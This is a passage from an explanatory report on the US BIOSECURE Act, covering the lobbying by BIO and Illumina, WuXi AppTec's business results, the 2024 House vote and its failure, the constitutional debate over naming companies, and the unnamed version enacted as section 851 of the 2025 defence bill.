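Companies' statements to investors are better evidence in one respect, because companies can be sued for misleading investors. Structure Therapeutics, a small drug developer, disclosed in March 2024 that a WuXi subsidiary was the only supplier of ingredients for a group of its heart drugs, as Endpoints News' *WuXi became a critical partner to biopharma companies* reported, but said it believed adequate alternatives existed. The head of Sound Pharmaceuticals, which was developing a drug for hearing loss, told Endpoints News that switching could delay him by two years. Large companies were much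 calmer. Novartis's finance chief called the effect "very manageable", and Roche expected a "fairly minimal impact".

So the ban would most likely have hurt small companies with one or two drugs in trials and a single Chinese supplier. Most of their patients would have been waiting for a new treatment rather than losing one they already had. The harm to them could still have been large under the January bill, which gave companies until mid-2025 at the latest.

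### From opposing the bill to asking for time

BIO initially opposed the bill. Axios (2024) reported that BIO's head, Rachel King, wrote to senators in February 2024 that their version would do "untold damage to the drug development supply chain". She also objected to naming companies, but did not mention WuXi AppTec, which was a BIO member. BioCentury's *BIO's Crowley explains position on Biosecure Act, efforts to ease impacts* reports that BIO complained that the bill set up no process for reviewing threats and instead singled out particular firms to drive out of the country permanently.

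On 5 March Gallagher asked Attorney General Merrick Garland to review BIO's lobbying under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who promote a foreign principal's interests in the United States to register with the government. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's summary of the request, *Letter to DOJ on U.S. Trade Group, BIO, Lobbying* (2024), Gallagher described BIO's advocacy as "on behalf of WuXi Apptec" and in line with the interests of the Chinese Communist Party. He also asked Garland to recommend changes to the law that would require trade groups to register if they lobbied for companies that posed a security risk.

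The accusation worked, although King's letter was weak evidence for it. BIO had many American members with Chinese suppliers, so it would have had good reason to oppose the bill even if WuXi AppTec had never joined.

It arrived on John Crowley's first day as BIO's chief executive. He initially defended BIO, saying it had a duty to tell Congress how a policy would affect patients. Within nine days he had withdrawn King's letter, endorsed the BIOSECURE Act and asked WuXi AppTec to resign, which it did on 13 March. Gallagher welcomed all three steps the next day in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Gallagher Issues Statement on Biotechnology Innovation Organization Endorsement of BIOSECURE Act* (2024).

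Crowley told BioCentury that WuXi AppTec's membership had been a conflict of interest and that BIO had to act in the national interest. He also said that supporting the bill gave BIO a "seat at the table". BioCentury pointed out that Republicans in Congress had suggested blacklisting lobbyists who represented Chinese companies, so BIO might have lost its influence if it had kept WuXi AppTec as a member. Of the 70 people who commented on BIO's position in BioCentury's survey, 49 percent disagreed with it and 20 percent agreed.

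Crowley had worked closely with WuXi Biologics for years as head of the drug company Amicus Therapeutics, so he knew what leaving WuXi would involve. BIO now argued for a slow separation. According to BioCentury's *Biopharma industry pushing for changes to Biosecure Act* (2024), the industry was hurrying to collect evidence before a House committee considered changes on 15 May. BIO sent Congress its survey on 8 May, in which Crowley asked for "a reasonable period of time" to end the dependence.

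Two days later, Wenstrup introduced H.R. 8333 with the clause that protected existing contracts until 2032. L.E.K. called this an "8-year buffer", and eight years was also the longest switching time in BIO's survey. The match suggests that the drafters took their date from the industry's figures, but doesn't prove it, since they had probably written most of the text before 8 May. Still, BIO had been talking to members of Congress since March, and it is hard to see where else the drafters would have got a transition of that length.

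BIO got its long transition for existing contracts only, and by endorsing the bill it had given up King's objection to naming companies.

### Did Illumina lobby for the bill?

After the House vote, BGI called the bill a "false flag" that would strengthen the monopoly of "one dominant U.S. player that has been lobbying for the bill". BGI did not name the company, but Illumina, with 80 percent of the market, is the only one that fits the description.

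BGI was right that Illumina lobbied Congress in support of the BIOSECURE Act. Disclosure forms filed by Illumina and its lobbying firms show this, BioSpace reported. Illumina stood to gain because the bill would have kept federal money from a competitor that had only just entered its home market.

However, Illumina's commercial interest does not make the bill's security rationale a pretext. Others could support the bill for good reasons even if Illumina's were selfish, and the facts about BGI's research with military hospitals do not depend on what Illumina told Congress. Illumina's interest also does not explain why the sponsors named the two WuXi companies, which do not compete with it in selling sequencers.

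### What happened to WuXi's business

By September 2024, some observers thought the bill was already working, though it had not become law. Max Smock, an analyst at the investment bank William Blair, wrote that it was well on its way to forcing drug manufacturing out of China, according to BioSpace. His firm's survey of drug companies found that WuXi AppTec's position in early-stage research had weakened since autumn 2023. In BioCentury's March survey, two thirds of those who answered the question said they were unlikely to sign a new contract with a Chinese manufacturer while the bill's fate was uncertain. American respondents to L.E.K.'s survey rated their confidence in such manufacturers at 3.1 out of 10, down from 6.1 before the bill, but they gave both scores at the same time and may have overstated their earlier confidence.

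WuXi AppTec's sales do not fit these predictions. Its American revenue fell by only 1.2 percent in the first half of 2024, then rose by 34.3 percent in 2025 to 31.25 billion yuan, according to WuXi AppTec's *Announcement of the Annual Results for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* (2026). American customers accounted for 72 percent of its revenue from continuing operations in 2025, so the company depended on them more than it had in 2023.

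WuXi AppTec continued to grow in 2026. Its total revenue for the first nine months was 45.54 billion yuan, 38.6 percent more than a year earlier, according to Zhang Yaqi (2026) on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Its unfilled orders rose by 36.4 percent, which would be unlikely if the industry were refusing to sign contracts with it. WuXi Biologics did worse in 2024, when its net profit for the first half fell by 24 percent, but it was also growing by 2026. Its revenue for the first half of that year rose by 18.4 percent, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

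WuXi AppTec may still have lost some customers because of the bill. Nearly three quarters of its growth in 2025 came from the division that makes peptides and similar molecules, the class that includes the active ingredient in Mounjaro and Zepbound. A company can grow through work on a few very successful drugs even while losing many small clients. WuXi AppTec's testing and biology divisions, which do much of the early research that Smock asked about, grew by only about 5 percent in 2025 after shrinking the year before. The bill is one possible reason, but small biotech companies were also short of money at the time.

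These results provide little evidence about the industry's main forecast of what would happen if companies had to leave WuXi. No company had to leave, because the bill lapsed and the December 2025 law had still not begun to restrict purchases a year later. The figures are evidence against the idea that the threat of a ban alone would drive American customers away.

WuXi AppTec did sell its cell and gene therapy operations in the United States and Britain, and later those in China, as well as its clinical research services and part of its stake in WuXi XDC, an associated company. Of these sales, the bill is most likely to have influenced that of the American cell therapy business, because a biotech company choosing a long-term manufacturer for its therapy had reason to avoid a supplier that Congress might ban. But the cell and gene therapy division had already made a gross loss of 158 million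 yuan in 2023, when the bill had barely been introduced, and WuXi AppTec blamed underused capacity. Its chairman, Ge Li, said in the company's results (WuXi AppTec, 2025) that selling the clinical research services would let it concentrate on its core business.

The company stayed in the United States. In November 2026 it was close to opening a large drug plant in Middletown, Delaware, according to *Middletown pharma plant co. removed from Pentagon blacklist* (Owens, 2026).

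## Why did the bill pass the House, fail in 2024 and become law a year later without the names?

Large majorities voted for the BIOSECURE Act in 2024, but to become law that year it had to be included in one of the big year-end bills, and a few senior members could keep it out. Opponents objected mainly to how Congress had named the companies. The sponsors dropped the names in 2025, and the bill became law that December.

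### The votes

The Senate's homeland security committee approved its version on 6 March 2024 by 11 votes to 1, and the House Oversight Committee approved H.R. 8333 on 15 May by 40 to 1. The first setback came in June, when the House Rules Committee, which decides what amendments reach the floor, refused to let members vote on adding the bill to the NDAA. Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, who became the bill's chief opponent, was the committee's senior Democrat, but he could not have kept the amendment out alone because Republicans held the majority.

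Republican leaders brought the bill to the floor on 9 September, during what members called "China week", under suspension of the rules, a fast procedure the House mostly uses for bills with little opposition. The procedure allows no amendments and requires two thirds of the votes cast, and the debate lasted forty minutes, according to the legislative tracker Plural Policy. With 387 members voting, the bill needed 258 votes and received 306, with 81 against and 44 members not voting, according to the roll call in the Congressional Record (2024).

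Republicans voted 195 to 2 in favour and Democrats 111 to 79, according to Congress Docket's *On Motion to Suspend the Rules and Pass, as Amended* (2024). The official roll call does not list parties. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, voted no. Axios pointed out in *China biotech crackdown divides House Dems* (2024) that the bill would be harder to attach to must-pass legislation without his support.

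Reluctance to act against China does not fully explain the 79 Democratic votes against the bill. Minutes earlier, the House had voted 351 to 36 for a fund to counter the Chinese government's influence abroad, and both McGovern and Jeffries supported it.

### The argument over the names

McGovern was an awkward opponent for the sponsors. He had helped write the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which American officials would use to bar BGI's goods in 2026, and China had banned him from entering the country. He also had an interest in the outcome, because WuXi Biologics planned to build a factory in his district. He told the House that this was "not the only reason" he was there.

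His main complaint, in the debate printed in the Congressional Record, was that nobody could tell him how the select committee had chosen the five companies. He had asked in classified and unclassified settings and received conflicting answers. Someone told him that WuXi Biologics was in the bill because it was on the Commerce Department's "unverified list" of foreign firms that officials have not been able to check. The department told him that it had taken the company off that list, and that such listings were common after the pandemic because inspections had been difficult. He then asked about the Entity List and the 1260H list, and WuXi Biologics was on neither.

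He also objected that a company Congress had named by mistake would have no way off the list. He said regulators had told him they disliked naming companies, because a company that saw its name in a bill could re-register in the Cayman Islands under another one.

The sponsors defended naming the companies. John Moolenaar, the select committee's chairman, said that Congress had a constitutional duty to write national security laws, and that this included naming companies that a foreign adversary controlled. He also said that courts had upheld laws naming Huawei and Kaspersky. Brad Wenstrup, the lead sponsor, said that the named firms collected genetic data and that Chinese law could compel them to share it. He rejected the complaint about procedure, saying, "The Chinese Communist Party does not get due process in America." He added that, as a member of the House Intelligence Committee, he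 knew that the United States does not bring its adversaries in for questioning.

Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democratic sponsor, tried to supply the evidence that McGovern said he had never seen. He showed the House a picture of WuXi Biologics' chief executive teaching alongside a Chinese general and noted that WuXi AppTec and WuXi Biologics shared a chairman. McGovern replied that Congress should sanction companies for doing something wrong, not because members disliked "who they have been affiliated with".

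Under the bill's criteria, military affiliation was enough for OMB to list a company that a foreign adversary's government directed or controlled, or that acted on that government's behalf. Krishnamoorthi's evidence was therefore relevant, but it covered only part of what OMB would have had to establish to list a company that Congress had not named. McGovern was asking the sponsors to show that WuXi Biologics met a standard like the one in their bill, and they did not do so on the floor.

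His argument was much weaker for BGI, and he hardly applied it to the company. All his detailed examples concerned WuXi Biologics, and he conceded that some of the five companies might deserve to be named. BGI was already on both of the lists he wanted Congress to consult. A bill that named only BGI would have answered his complaint about missing agency findings, but not his objection that a named company could never get off the list.

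### Could a named company have got off the list?

Krishnamoorthi told McGovern that the bill did have a process, in which OMB would review the list at least once a year and modify it "as appropriate". Subsection (f)(4) of the bill contains that provision, but it would not have helped BGI.

McGovern was right, because the bill itself named the five companies in its definition of a company of concern, which OMB could not change. According to the official summary, reproduced by Congress Docket, OMB's list "must include" the five. Krishnamoorthi partly conceded the point, saying that the process "could use more detail" and offering to work with McGovern on it.

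McGovern's argument about new names and the Cayman Islands was weaker. The bill also covered a named company's successors, but only if they met the test of government direction or control, so a re-registered firm might have escaped for a time. But the OMB process he preferred had the same problem. It would have given a company private notice and 90 days to reply before the public learned anything, which is better warning than a bill in Congress gives. The advantage of an agency list is that officials can add the new name without another act of Congress.

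### Is it constitutional to name a company?

The Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a particular person or group without a trial. English parliaments used them to execute or banish opponents. A law that names someone is an attainder only if it also punishes them. To decide whether it does, American courts ask whether the burden resembles historical punishments, whether it reasonably serves a purpose other than punishment, and whether Congress intended to punish.

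Moolenaar described the precedents correctly. In 2018 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a law that barred agencies from using the products of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. The judges held that Congress had acted to protect the government's computers, not to punish the firm. In 2020 a federal judge in Texas upheld a similar law against Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. The Huawei law is the closer precedent because it also restricted contractors and grant recipients. The judge reasoned that Huawei could still sell to everyone else in the country, and rejected the company's separate claim that Congress had denied it due process.

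The BIOSECURE Act would probably have survived a legal challenge too, since it restricted only what federal money could buy. Its legal case became a little stronger on 6 December 2024, when the appeals court in Washington rejected the same argument from TikTok. The law TikTok challenged named the company and threatened to shut it out of the American market, a far heavier burden than losing federal customers.

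But both of Moolenaar's examples had involved some kind of hearing. Before the Kaspersky law took effect, the Department of Homeland Security had ordered agencies to remove the company's software and had considered its written objections. Huawei executives had testified publicly in 2012 before the House Intelligence Committee, whose practice Wenstrup cited as a reason not to question anyone. The courts did not require such a hearing before a company was named. Still, the precedents show that Congress could have heard from the WuXi companies before naming them, and McGovern was asking for little more than that.

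### Left out of two year-end bills

After the House vote, the bill needed floor time in the Senate, which leaders rarely give to a single bill late in a session. The Senate can pass a bill quickly by unanimous consent, but one senator's objection prevents this. Axios reported that Rand Paul of Kentucky, the senior Republican on the homeland security committee, was likely to object because he shared McGovern's concern about singling out companies. Wenstrup told Axios that he hoped senators on the intelligence committee would help, and that the bill might pass without being attached to a must-pass package.

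In practice, the NDAA was the bill's best chance of becoming law. The leaders of the two armed services committees negotiate its final text with the party leaders in each chamber. By custom, they accept a provision in another committee's jurisdiction only if that committee's chairman and its senior member from the other party both agree. The BIOSECURE Act therefore needed the agreement of four people. James Comer, who chaired House Oversight, and Gary Peters, who chaired Senate Homeland Security, supported the bill. Their counterparts, Jamie Raskin and Rand Paul, reportedly refused to agree.

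Paul's refusal was predictable from what he had said about singling out companies. Raskin's was less predictable, because Comer had thanked him on the House floor in September for his work on the bill. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) attributed the bill's failure in 2024 partly to concerns about due process.

The negotiators published the defence bill on 7 December 2024 without the BIOSECURE Act. The act's supporters then tried to attach it to the spending bill that Congress needed to pass before Christmas to keep the government open, but failed again. The act lapsed when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025.

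Two signatures therefore mattered more than the bill's 306 votes in the House. The fast procedure used in September may have contributed to this. The bill had far more than a simple majority, so it would very likely have passed under ordinary rules too, which could have allowed amendments. McGovern said he could support a version with a proper process and that members could write one within days. He might not have kept his word, but the sponsors didn't test his offer, and three months later they needed the consent of people with the same complaint.

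### The law without names

In 2025 Bill Hagerty and Peters reintroduced the bill in the Senate without the five names, and in October the Senate added it to its version of the defence bill, the NDAA. The House passed the compromise NDAA by 312 to 112 on 10 December (McGuireWoods Consulting, *BIOSECURE Act Included in the National Defense Authorization Act*, 2025), and the Senate followed. President Trump signed it on 18 December, with the BIOSECURE Act as section 851 (Arnold & Porter, *The BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law in the United States*, 2025). Those votes are weak evidence of support for the BIOSECURE Act itself, since members were voting on the whole defence bill.

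The bill probably passed because the names were dropped. Paul had become chairman of the Senate committee in January 2025, so by custom his agreement mattered at least as much as before, and the bill still passed. But this was not the only change. Republicans now controlled both chambers, and Morrison Foerster noted that several adjustments in the final text favoured the industry.

Counsel Stack's *Protests* reprints section 851 as a note to the federal code. The section has two main routes to the label "biotechnology company of concern":

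1. The company is on the Defense Department's 1260H list, and OMB determines that it is involved to any extent in biotechnology equipment or services.
2. OMB finds that the company meets the same three criteria as in the 2024 bill, on government control, biotechnology and national security risk.

The first route's biotechnology requirement was a late addition. In the Senate's version, being on the 1260H list was enough, even for a company that had nothing to do with biotechnology, according to JD Supra's *US House Passes FY 2026 NDAA that Includes BIOSECURE*.

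BGI and MGI fall under the first route. Both were on the 1260H list when Trump signed the law, as Tiber Creek Group's *Fiscal Year 2026 NDAA* (2025) noted, and OMB can hardly deny that they are involved in biotechnology, since BGI sequences DNA and MGI makes sequencing machines. The department added Complete Genomics to the list in June 2026. The law therefore covers three of the five companies that Congress had wanted to name. WuXi AppTec came off the list in November 2026 and WuXi Biologics was never on it, so OMB would have to make its own case against either company.

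| | House bill, September 2024 | Law of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies named | five | none |
| What brings BGI in | the bill's own definition | the 1260H list, plus OMB's finding that it works in biotechnology |
| Notice from OMB and 90 days to reply | not for the five | not for companies on the 1260H list |
| BGI's way out | another act of Congress | removal from the 1260H list by the Defense Department or a court |
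| When a contractor's supply deal counts against it | if it "knows or has reason to believe" federal work will need a banned product | only if it "knows" |
| Ban on BGI begins, if officials use all the time allowed | about 18 months after enactment | about 32 months after enactment, in August 2028 |
| Older contracts protected until | 1 January 2032 | five years after the purchasing rules change, so June 2033 on the same timetable |

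BGI gained less from this than the missing names suggest. Section 851 requires OMB to give notice and consider a reply only when it lists a company under its own criteria, so BGI gets no hearing from OMB, just as in 2024. BGI has no right to a hearing from the Defense Department either. As the law firm Goodwin (2025) explains, the department does not have to warn a company before listing it or disclose its evidence while it deliberates. Any company on OMB's list may ask to be removed, and OMB must answer within 90 days, but it could not properly grant BGI's request while BGI remains on the Defense Department's 1260H list.

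However, a court can now examine the reasons for listing a company. Latham & Watkins' *BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law Limiting Grants With Biotechnology Companies of Concern* notes that the act gives companies on the 1260H list no specific way to shed the label, but that some have sued over their listings. WuXi AppTec did so in 2026, and the judge found that the Defense Department had misread its own sources. If Congress had named WuXi AppTec in 2024, pointing out such mistakes would hardly have helped the company in court, because judges do not check Congress's facts the way they check an agency's. McGovern's worry about a company named in error was therefore well founded, and the 2025 law partly addresses it.

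Leaving BGI's name out of the statute has a drawback for those who wanted the company excluded permanently. A later administration could take BGI off the 1260H list without asking Congress, perhaps as part of a trade deal with China. If the statute had named BGI, Congress would have had to change the law to remove it.

The final text also addressed a remaining fear that drug makers could lose Medicaid sales too. A drug maker has to sign a pricing agreement with the Department of Veterans Affairs before Medicaid will cover its drugs, and the ban could have stopped the department from signing. Under subsection (l), a company counts as having an agreement if it offered to comply and would have had one without the ban. Another new exception lets agencies buy medical products in direct response to a declared public health emergency.

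### Where the law stood in December 2026

OMB had until 18 December 2026 to publish its first list, as National Law Review noted. In the first days of that month, the press had still not reported its publication. Guidance is due within 180 days of the list, and the council that maintains the federal purchasing rules then has a year to amend them. The ban begins 60 days after that amendment for companies from the 1260H list and 90 days after it for the others. Until then, a federal laboratory can order from MGI without breaking section 851.

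Other rules already restrict BGI. The defence law for fiscal year 2024, from which negotiators had dropped the first BGI provision, barred the Defense Department from contracting with companies on the 1260H list starting on 30 June 2026. From 30 June 2027, the department may not buy their goods through other suppliers either. Since the import ban of October 2026, customs officers might also turn away a new MGI machine that a civilian laboratory orders from China.
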